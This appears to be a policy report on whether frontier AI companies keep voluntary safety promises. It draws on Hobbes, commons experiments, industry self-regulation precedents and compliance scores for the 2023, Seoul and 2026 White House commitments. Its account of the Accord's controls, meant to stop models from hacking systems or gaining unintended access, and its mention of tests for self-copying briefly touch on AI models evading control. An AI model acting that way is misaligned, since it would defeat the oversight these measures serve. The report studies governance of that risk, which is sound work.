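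Kavka suggested a further answer. A person who allows himself to cheat only in rare cases, where the gain is vast and he is almost sure to get away with it, has to recognise those cases, and people easily fool themselves about opportunities they want to take. This is a good reason to distrust a developer's own estimate of q, but it is unlikely to persuade the developer, which will think it has allowed for its own optimism.

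The more useful answers reduce q. If rivals learn of a breach within weeks, they can respond before the lead becomes decisive. If a government can take control of the winning system or regulate its use, the winner is still subject to the power of other men. These answers don't depend on the developer's good sense, but they do require someone outside the company who is watching and able to act.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

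In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it was forming a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is processing power, which in practice means access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

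The promise was a gift to the public, in Hobbes's sense. But the announcement also asked researchers to join the team, including good ones who had never worked on the subject. Anyone who took a job there because of the promised compute had performed first. OpenAI was then in the Foole's position, because it had the researchers' work but had not yet done its own part.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported on 21 May 2024 that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to about six people familiar with its work. They said the team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget and that senior executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Most said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. One said it had existed from the start.

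The evidence is limited because Kahn's sources were anonymous, OpenAI did not respond to him, and his report contains no usage figures from the company. But Leike said under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of Kahn's sources supported his account.

OpenAI could have argued that it had not broken its promise. The four years do not end until July 2027, and the promise set no yearly schedule. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year or most of the total in the fourth year. The announcement also promised the compute for the problem rather than to the team, and said that many teams would contribute, so OpenAI might have counted work done elsewhere. These arguments would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published a running total. It had called the team its "chief basic research bet", but by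 Kahn's account it turned down the team's requests and then, within a year, disbanded it. People who had relied on the promise could reasonably take that as a sign that OpenAI did not intend to keep it.

Sutskever left in mid-May and Leike followed within hours, according to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024). On 17 May Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI reassigned the rest of the team, which had numbered about 25. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, according to *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024). In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to that explanation but thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

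Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They described a greater emphasis on testing models under development, which may have been a sensible change of research strategy. But Kahn quotes nothing from them about what had happened to the 20%.

### Who shut OpenAI out

On the day Kahn's report appeared, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The governments had negotiated the text beforehand, and Leike's complaint was only four days old, so they probably never considered the compute promise. But the governments did not exclude OpenAI later, and its rivals did not exclude it when they signed the White House Accord with it in September 2026.

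Under Hobbes's sixth law of nature, a man should pardon past offences, including broken promises, if the offender repents and gives security for the future. OpenAI had not admitted any offence, and the security it gave at Seoul was another voluntary promise.

Some employees did what Hobbes expected confederates to do and left OpenAI. At least six other safety researchers had left in the months before Kahn's report. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

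The missing compute cannot explain all these departures. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. The departures were also a smaller penalty for the company than their number suggests. Many of those who left worked on long-term safety, and if OpenAI had decided to spend less on that work, it could spare some of them. Schulman's departure is harder to dismiss as a loss the company could spare.

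Employees who left also had reason to keep quiet. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, the company could take back their shares, which for many were worth a great deal, if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company would fix the agreements. Until then, the people best placed to expose a broken promise stood to lose money if they did. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

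So OpenAI lost something, mostly staff and trust, but no group that Hobbes would call a confederation cast it out. A likely reason is that a defensive alliance protects its members, whereas under the Seoul commitments companies mainly agreed to restrain themselves. Hobbes's covenant-breaker needs his allies' protection and dies if they expel him. If the governments had turned OpenAI away, they would have embarrassed it but also released it from a promise.

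## What experiments and older industries show about promises without an outside enforcer

Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on how people treat someone who breaks a promise, which researchers can observe. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested his claim on volunteers playing for small sums of money. Some groups could talk and make agreements, some could fine one another, and some could do both. No outsider enforced the agreements.

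### A game about a shared resource

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Any user can take too much from such a resource, and it fails if everyone does. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes a laboratory version of this problem. In each round, eight players received 10 tokens each, or 25 in a harder version, and divided them between two markets. One market paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The other stood for the shared resource and paid 23 − 0.25X cents a token, where X was the total number of tokens the group put in, so each token earned less as the group put in more.

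The group as a whole did best by putting in 36 tokens, but players who thought only of their own earnings would put in 8 each, or 64. To see the temptation, suppose all eight agree to put in 4 tokens. Each then makes 40 cents more than those tokens would have earned at the fixed rate. A player with 10 tokens who breaks the agreement and puts in all of them makes 85 cents more. One with 25 tokens can put in 22 and make 121 cents more, while the others' gain falls from 40 cents to 22. (The experimenters halved the payments in the 25-token version to keep the stakes similar.)

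The average yield in the table is the group's gain over the fixed rate as a share of the largest possible gain. Purely selfish play would yield about 40%. The last figure comes from Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, and the rest come from her 1999 review.

| What the group could do | Tokens each | Yield | Yield after the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|---|
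| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% | |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | |
| Fine one another, without talking | 25 | 39% | gain wiped out |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on a plan and set their own fines | 25 | 93% | 90% |

The players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 chances (about 5%) in the 10-token version, and 13% of the time with 25 tokens. Groups that could talk only once also did better than silent groups, though by less. Standard game theory predicts that talking will change nothing, because anyone can promise restraint and then cheat. The players also knew the session would end within two hours, so by the argument about known end dates they should never have cooperated.

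The players saw only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. They still scolded the unknown cheater, and a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheater stop.

Players also punished one another, although the punisher bore the cost and everybody shared the benefit. They could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. They mostly fined people who had taken too much, but some who had been fined took revenge on light users they suspected of fining them. Groups that had not talked spent so much on punishment that they ended up no better off.

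The best results came from groups that wrote their own rules. The experimenters invited back experienced players and let six groups decide whether to have fines and how large they should be. Four groups agreed on a plan and a scale of fines, and they broke their agreements 4% of the time. The two groups that did not agree had a defection rate of 42% and a yield of 56%. Six groups is a small sample, and those that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the rules probably don't explain the whole difference.

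### How far the laboratory answers Hobbes

Later work supports the finding about talk more firmly than the one about fines. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of 45 results from social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, which means the average participant who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a similar result from a computerised resource game that Ostrom helped run.

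In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that letting players punish one another raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not they could also make agreements. Agreements did significantly better. A drafter who can get rivals to either meet regularly or accept mutual penalties should probably start with the meetings.

Balliet also found that talking face to face had more than twice the effect of written messages. The heads of AI companies announced their support for a slower pace through public statements, which are closer to written messages. They would also find it harder than eight volunteers to turn a conversation into action, because each would have to persuade a board, investors and staff.

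The experiments show that unenforced promises can change what people do, but they do not refute Hobbes, whose claim was about security. The players could not injure one another, and someone who cooperated while everyone else cheated lost less than the price of a coffee. The experimenters also acted as a limited sovereign. When one player fined another, they deducted the money, and the offender could not refuse to pay. AI developers could agree on a schedule of fines, but they would still need somebody to collect them.

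Adding an outside enforcer does not always help either. Ostrom describes an experiment by Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests. In five villages, participants could talk before deciding how much time to spend harvesting. In five others, a rule limited harvesting time to the level that was best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a private penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the rule harvested more than those who could talk. If this carries over to companies, a weakly enforced safety law could do worse than a well-run agreement, because people may stop restraining themselves once an outside enforcer is responsible for restraining them.

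### Chemical makers without penalties

American chemical companies tried something like an agreement without fines. Their trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to endorse the programme's principles and work towards codes of practice in areas such as pollution and plant safety. During the first decade, members did not need outside certification that they were following the codes, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

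Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data on the emissions that American plants had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members. The industry became cleaner over the period, but members improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly.

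Dirtier companies may have been keener to join because they had more to gain from a better public image. That could explain why members started out worse, but not why they failed to catch up. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for differences between members and non-members, and estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. King and Lenox thought that a programme without sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation without doing the work. The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

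Responsible Care shows why good behaviour in the laboratory may not carry over to companies. A player who heard the others complain had to sit with them again before the next round, but a plant manager could miss a target without hearing from any other company. Members were also expected to improve continuously, which made it hard for other members to tell who had broken a promise.

### Nuclear operators who inspected one another

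The American nuclear industry built a stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The title of Joseph Rees's book on how INPO worked, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against them all.

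INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant, usually about every two years, and grades it from 1 to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but reveals them to the heads of all the companies at a private annual meeting. Rees found that executives badly wanted to avoid a poor grade in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums, so companies paid more if they had a poor grade.

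Peer pressure had limits, and INPO needed the federal regulator's power to get its way with a company that could tolerate embarrassment. For years INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, who did little about it. In March 1987 the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's leaders a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and its president both left early in 1988.

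Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply during the 1980s. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. Rees thought that INPO depended on the regulator to back it up.

AI developers could copy the peer inspections and the private grades, but they would find it harder to copy the openness. Most American power companies at the time had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing another company how they ran a plant. An AI developer that lets a competitor's engineers inspect its training runs may give away its most valuable secrets. Using an independent evaluator avoids part of this problem, but the evaluator lacks a peer's expertise, and the developer would feel less shame than if it failed in front of an equal.

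### Biologists who paused

The closest precedent for a pause on research comes from molecular biology. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories, several of them leaders in the field, promised to hold off too.

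The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety precautions graded by risk and recommended that scientists still not attempt the most dangerous experiments. Researchers appear to have respected the pause, although nobody was policing their laboratories. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. Scientists who broke them then risked losing their laboratory's funding.

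This promise was easy to keep because it covered a short list of experiments, was expected to end with a conference, and involved biologists who could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it. Few of them had money at stake. Once they did, compliance became less reliable, even under the funder's rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the funder had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the resulting material and started again.

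The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, so companies followed them voluntarily. Frontier developers are in the same position, since they pay for their research with revenue and investment. A government would need leverage over them other than research funding.

### Merchants who refused to hire cheats

In the eleventh century, a community of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders did business around the Mediterranean through agents in distant ports. A merchant in Cairo who sent goods to Sicily had to trust his agent there to report the true selling price. The economic historian Avner Greif used letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to reconstruct how the traders handled this risk. In his account, they told one another how agents had behaved, and none of them would employ an agent who had cheated any other trader in the group. When word spread around 1055 that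 an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a trader's money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him.

Unlike Hobbes, Greif also explains why merchants would join a boycott on behalf of someone else. An honest agent expects future work from the whole community and would lose all of it by cheating. A known cheat has no such work to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore prefers to hire honest agents out of self-interest, which is enough to sustain the boycott.

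Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this history in 2012, arguing that the letters show traders also using courts and offer little evidence of punishment by the whole community. Even if Greif is right, his mechanism works only where members need one another's business, and AI developers rarely hire one another. A boycott by suppliers, customers or prospective employees would work the same way only if each of them preferred to deal with careful developers.

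### A model of an AI race

No experiment or industry closely resembles competition between frontier developers, so some researchers have modelled it mathematically. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, imagine two developers racing for a prize, B. A careful developer pays for safety precautions and advances at speed 1, while a careless one skips them and advances at a speed s greater than 1. The winner takes the prize, or both share it if they finish together. But with probability r, a careless winner has a disaster and loses everything.

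The model assumes that the prize is much larger than anything the developers earn along the way. Two careful developers get B/2 each. Two careless ones finish s times sooner but risk losing the prize, so over the same length of time each gets s(1 − r)B/2. Both are better off being careful if s(1 − r) is less than 1, which means that

r > 1 − 1/s.

Now take a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, it gets B/2 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of B/4. If it is careless, it gets s(1 − r)B against a careful rival and half that against a careless one, an average of 3s(1 − r)B/4. Being careful pays only if

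r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If carelessness makes a developer 50% faster, then s = 1.5 and the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is between them, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but each has an incentive to be careless. Above 78%, self-interest is enough to make them careful. As the number of developers grows beyond two, this upper range shrinks until self-interest is not enough at any level of risk.

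Han and colleagues then let the developers agree, before the race begins, to be careful. If either declines, both are free to take risks. If both agree and one breaks its word, its rival or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that punishes its rival also loses some speed. The model tracks a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategies have done well. One of the possible strategies is to sign the agreement and then cheat.

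When the risk lies between the two thresholds, agreements backed by punishment produce more safety than punishment alone. They also leave developers free to take risks below the lower threshold, where, in the model, speed benefits everyone and penalizing all risk-taking would do harm. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments need some form of enforcement to be effective, so their model shows a greater need for enforcement than their title suggests.

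The model's treatment of disaster is its weakest part when applied to frontier AI. In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings but harms nobody else. If it could also kill bystanders, a risk far below 33% would be too high for society, and a developer that openly refused to sign would be as dangerous as one that signed and cheated. The scheme takes no action against developers that refuse to sign. The model also assumes that an honest signatory can identify a cheat and slow it down, which no AI company has an obvious way of doing to another. The model shows that enforced commitments can work under its assumptions, but it can't establish that those assumptions describe any actual race.

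### Which conditions AI developers meet

Successful groups usually knew exactly who belonged to them. Having few members may also help, but that is less certain. INPO had more than fifty member companies, and *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, a survey of research on shared resources, lists the effect of group size among the unsolved puzzles. There are few frontier AI developers, and the White House Accord names its six signatories. But it leaves out Chinese developers, and restraint by the six achieves less if a company outside the accord can take the lead.

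AI developers also deal with one another repeatedly. They release models several times a year and meet through the Frontier Model Forum, so a company that cheats will have to face the others again, and it will care about that unless it expects to win decisively. At these meetings, they could compare what each company had promised with what it had done, as the laboratory groups did. The Forum, as founded, does not require them to do this.

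AI developers are harder to monitor than the laboratory players, who learned the group's total after every round, or the nuclear companies, which could walk through one another's plants. Ostrom reports that among 178 groups of forest users, those that monitored more had denser forests, whether or not they were formally organised. Outsiders can see when an AI company releases a model but not how much computing power it gives to safety research, as the researchers who relied on OpenAI's 20% promise discovered. Embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent to INPO's inspectors, but only some developers have begun to use them.

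Penalties worked best when they could start small. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom lists features of institutions that have kept shared resources productive for generations, including sanctions that start very low and increase with repeated offences. About two-thirds of more than 100 later studies supported her list. She found no group in the field that ended cooperation for good after a single breach, which is the threat the simplest repeated-game argument relies on. INPO could move from a poor grade to a higher insurance premium and then to a confrontation with a company's directors. The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed on no penalties. If one cheats, the others can complain or abandon the Accord, and the offender may welcome its end. They could start with a milder penalty, such as a grade read out privately to the other chief executives.

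Nuclear companies that broke their promises risked having the government shut a plant, and biologists eventually risked losing their grants. Everyone knew what conduct would bring these penalties. INPO's inspectors could warn a stubborn company that the regulator would step in next. The American government has not said what it would do to a company that broke the Accord, and the Accord's auditors have no comparable authority to invoke.

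## How well AI developers have kept their promises since 2023

A penalty is useful only if someone can tell that a company has broken its promise, and AI developers have worded many of their promises too vaguely for that. In July 2023, for example, seven companies told the White House that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". To check whether they did, someone would have to decide how much power such a team needs and what evidence would show that the team has it.

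### How to score a pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure whether developers kept their promises. The 2023 pledge contained eight commitments, and the White House set no standard for fulfilling any of them. The paper turned phrases from the pledge into 30 yes-or-no items. A single sentence about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children became four items. A company earned the point for its trust and safety team if it publicly identified the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority to deal with risks.

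Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on every item, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring took a good deal of judgement, and a gap of a few points between two companies means little.

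A score of this kind measures what a company discloses, and the company's conduct may be better than its disclosures suggest. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. A company may also have a good reason not to publish, since a detailed description of its security could help a thief. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which did not sign the 2023 pledge, shows how the method can miss real work. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks but has not published the results, so it would have earned no points for those tests.

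Companies may also have kept their promises less well than their scores indicate. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also left out press reports. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although Kahn had reported months earlier that the company repeatedly refused its safety team the computing power it had promised.

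A score also cannot show whether the promise made any difference. A company that tested its models for years before signing gets the same point as one that started testing because it signed, even though only the second has shown that its promises can change what it does.

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

The average signatory earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, and had only five months before the scoring ended.

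In Wang and colleagues' table of scores, the averages for the eight commitments differ even more than the averages for most of the companies.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark audio and images made by AI | 92% |
| Publish reports on their models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
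| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 23% |

The top score, for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images and got full credit by default. The other half averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them follow a shared industry standard for labelling content.

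The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it and without its developer's safeguards. The companies had promised to store the weights securely, give access only to staff who need it and look for insiders who might steal them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed evidence of two of these three measures, and ten companies showed none. The paper's text gives Palantir 0% and its table gives 100%, so the average score is 17% if the text is right and 23% if the table is.

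A company's silence is also weaker evidence of non-compliance for this commitment than for any other. Some of the companies barely develop models, and Meta was releasing the weights of its leading models at the time, which left it less to protect after release. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security, but point out that at least one company had provided evidence for each of the three measures. The others could therefore have disclosed more.

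The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the higher scores are weak evidence that signing changed anything, because those companies may have promised what they were already doing or planned to do.

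Members of the Frontier Model Forum did better still, averaging 74% against 41% for non-members. The Forum has published technical advice on carrying out commitments, but the gap is weak evidence that this work raised members' scores. Its members are mostly large companies that develop the most advanced models, and they earned some of their points just for belonging, because the researchers accepted membership as evidence of sharing information about risks.

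Some companies also assessed their own compliance, more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted that only as public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that these covered its AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each of its commitments beside what the company has done about it, so outsiders can at least see which claims to dispute.

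### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 made a promise that was easier to check. They agreed to assess the severe risks their models might pose, set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. If they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework setting this out before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen.

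For three of the leading signatories, the promise to publish a framework required little new work. Anthropic and OpenAI had released theirs in 2023, and Google released its own a few days before the Seoul announcement. The companies without frameworks are a better test of whether the promise changed behavior. Wildeford noted that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all published theirs around the time of the Paris summit. They might have done so eventually anyway, but five companies are unlikely to have finished at the same time by chance, and the promise had a deadline that no company could miss unnoticed. Their timing is the clearest sign since 2023 that a voluntary promise has changed what AI developers do.

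Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the spring of 2025. The other eight, including Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China, still had none in November. Some of the eight were far from the frontier, and one, Inflection, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. These companies may have thought a framework for catastrophic risks was pointless when none of their models could cause a catastrophe. But they had promised to publish one, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking that promise.

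A company could also meet the deadline without doing much. xAI published a draft on the day the Paris summit opened, but it covered only future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that the company had missed that date without acknowledging it. xAI published the final version in August. A checklist of which companies had published a framework by February would have counted xAI as keeping its promise.

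The pledge now matters less for the largest developers, because California law has required them to publish a framework since January 2026.

### Late and missing safety reports

In the 2023 pledge, companies also promised to publish a report on every significant new model that the pledge covered. The report, usually called a model card or system card, would include the safety tests they had run. In three cases from 2025, developers fell short of this promise or found a way around it.

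Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

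Google's explanation that the release was experimental is weak because the public was already using the model. A report is useful to outsiders mainly when they are deciding whether to rely on a model or object to its release. If a company can postpone the report by calling a release experimental, it can choose when its promise applies.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said that none would follow. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model". According to Wang and colleagues, the July 2023 version of the reporting pledge covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the version that later signatories accepted covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. GPT-4.1 met neither condition, so OpenAI had probably not broken its promise, but people who had heard only that it would report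 on its new models could reasonably have expected a report.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and described it as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly have said that the model was too weak to need a report. It published a model card about six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly, while an adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not signed the 2023 pledge. But at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

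All three companies could argue that they had done the important part by testing the model. They may well be right, but nobody outside the companies could confirm it at the time. Two of them eventually published a card, which suggests that secrecy was not essential. The delays lasted weeks and are minor compared with a refusal to test, but they show that companies sometimes fail to keep a promise on time when doing so would hold up a release.

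### What the White House Accord commits its signatories to

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 could have learned from these disputes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up what the President and the companies agreed at the White House that day as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord's text is more specific, but it leaves the companies much freedom.

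It opens with a belief. The signatories write that "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which anyone could agree with and nobody could break. They then describe four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
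- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Press accounts differ in how compulsory they make these layers sound. The Tribune writes that companies "must" implement the controls, National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says they "should", and Business Standard says they "are expected to". The layers themselves begin with bare verbs such as "implement" and "designate". The closest thing to a promise is the signatories' closing statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is firmer than a belief or a recommendation, but it has no date, and it depends on what "this"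 requires.

The audit requires less than it seems to, because the auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designed a control to catch one in ten attempts to extract instructions for a chemical weapon, and the control did so, an honest auditor could report that it was operating as intended. A stricter text would have set a level of performance or required the auditor to judge whether the controls were good enough.

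Under the Accord, when an auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee is to make sure that the company deals with it, but the signatories did not promise to delay a release or stop training in the meantime. The auditor's findings go to the committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them or send them to the government. Besides lacking penalties and a common testing method, the Accord puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review observes.

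None of the Accord's four layers provides for experts embedded in the companies, although some press accounts said the Accord did. The idea comes from Amodei, who had called for embedded evaluators earlier in September, and Altman had pledged that OpenAI would accept them too. An "external auditor or evaluator" could be embedded if a company allowed it, but a firm that visited once a year and read the documents it was given would also satisfy the text.

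The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the Accord for letting developers choose their own auditors, which avoids the delays and rigidity of government licensing. The argument has some force, since few people outside the companies know how to test these systems, and a licensing agency might take years to find them. But an auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies, which the issuers of securities choose and pay, gave high ratings to many of the mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

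On 3 December 2026, officials met the companies and announced dates, which corrected part of the problem. Each company is to form its internal team and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December, which is also the deadline for hiring an auditor, according to CNA. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, the target date for the board committee's review.

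Anyone can check most of these milestones if the companies announce what they have done, because they mainly concern whether a team, an auditor or a document exists. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards, so an auditor hired in December may have no agreed minimum to measure the company against until the end of January. The White House has not said whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own.

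### A stricter test for agreements with companies

The American government already has a test for when to trust a company's promises about national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and sometimes approves one on condition that the parties sign an agreement, for example to keep customers' data in the country. A 2018 law requires the Committee to consider whether such an agreement is likely to be effective, and whether the Committee can verify compliance in an appropriate way, monitor the company and enforce the terms.

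The Accord would probably have some effect if the companies kept it. Any signatory without an independent board committee or an outside auditor would have to get one, and people inside the company worried about a model would have somewhere to take their concerns. It is hard to say more because the signatories did not specify how well their controls must work.

It would be easy to check that the auditor has a contract and that the committee meets, but very hard to check the quality of the controls. The auditor will do some monitoring, but it will report to the company. The government's own monitoring so far consists of a meeting. If officials hold more meetings and publish which milestones each company has met, the Accord will be easier to monitor than the 2023 pledge, for which nobody set up a way to track progress.

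The Accord clearly fails on enforcement because nothing in it would let anyone fine a signatory. By contrast, the Committee fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking an agreement connected with its merger with Sprint, a penalty it disclosed in 2024. The Cato Institute replies that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break a public promise. Its power to do so depends on consumer law rather than on anything the signatories agreed to.

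A foreign buyer accepts the Committee's terms because the government can otherwise block the purchase, so it gets something in return and loses it if it cheats. In Hobbes's terms, this is a covenant backed by a sovereign. The AI companies did not need the Accord to train or sell anything, so it may seem unfair to hold their one-page statement to the same standard. For the same reason, a government that relies on the Accord for national security accepts a much weaker assurance than it would demand from a foreign company buying a telephone network.

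### Were the kept promises the cheap ones?

A cynic would expect companies to keep promises that are easy to keep or help sell the product, and to neglect the rest, and much of the evidence fits. All sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored had described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five had published safety evaluations. All sixteen belonged to a body for sharing information, a consortium run by the American government's AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government.

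But companies also did badly on some promises that would have cost very little. No company got the point for supporting efforts to help citizens understand AI, which a large company could easily have afforded. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws in AI systems, although such programmes are common in the software industry and help the companies that run them. The companies probably neglected these promises because nobody was checking, which meant that nobody inside the company had to make sure they were kept.

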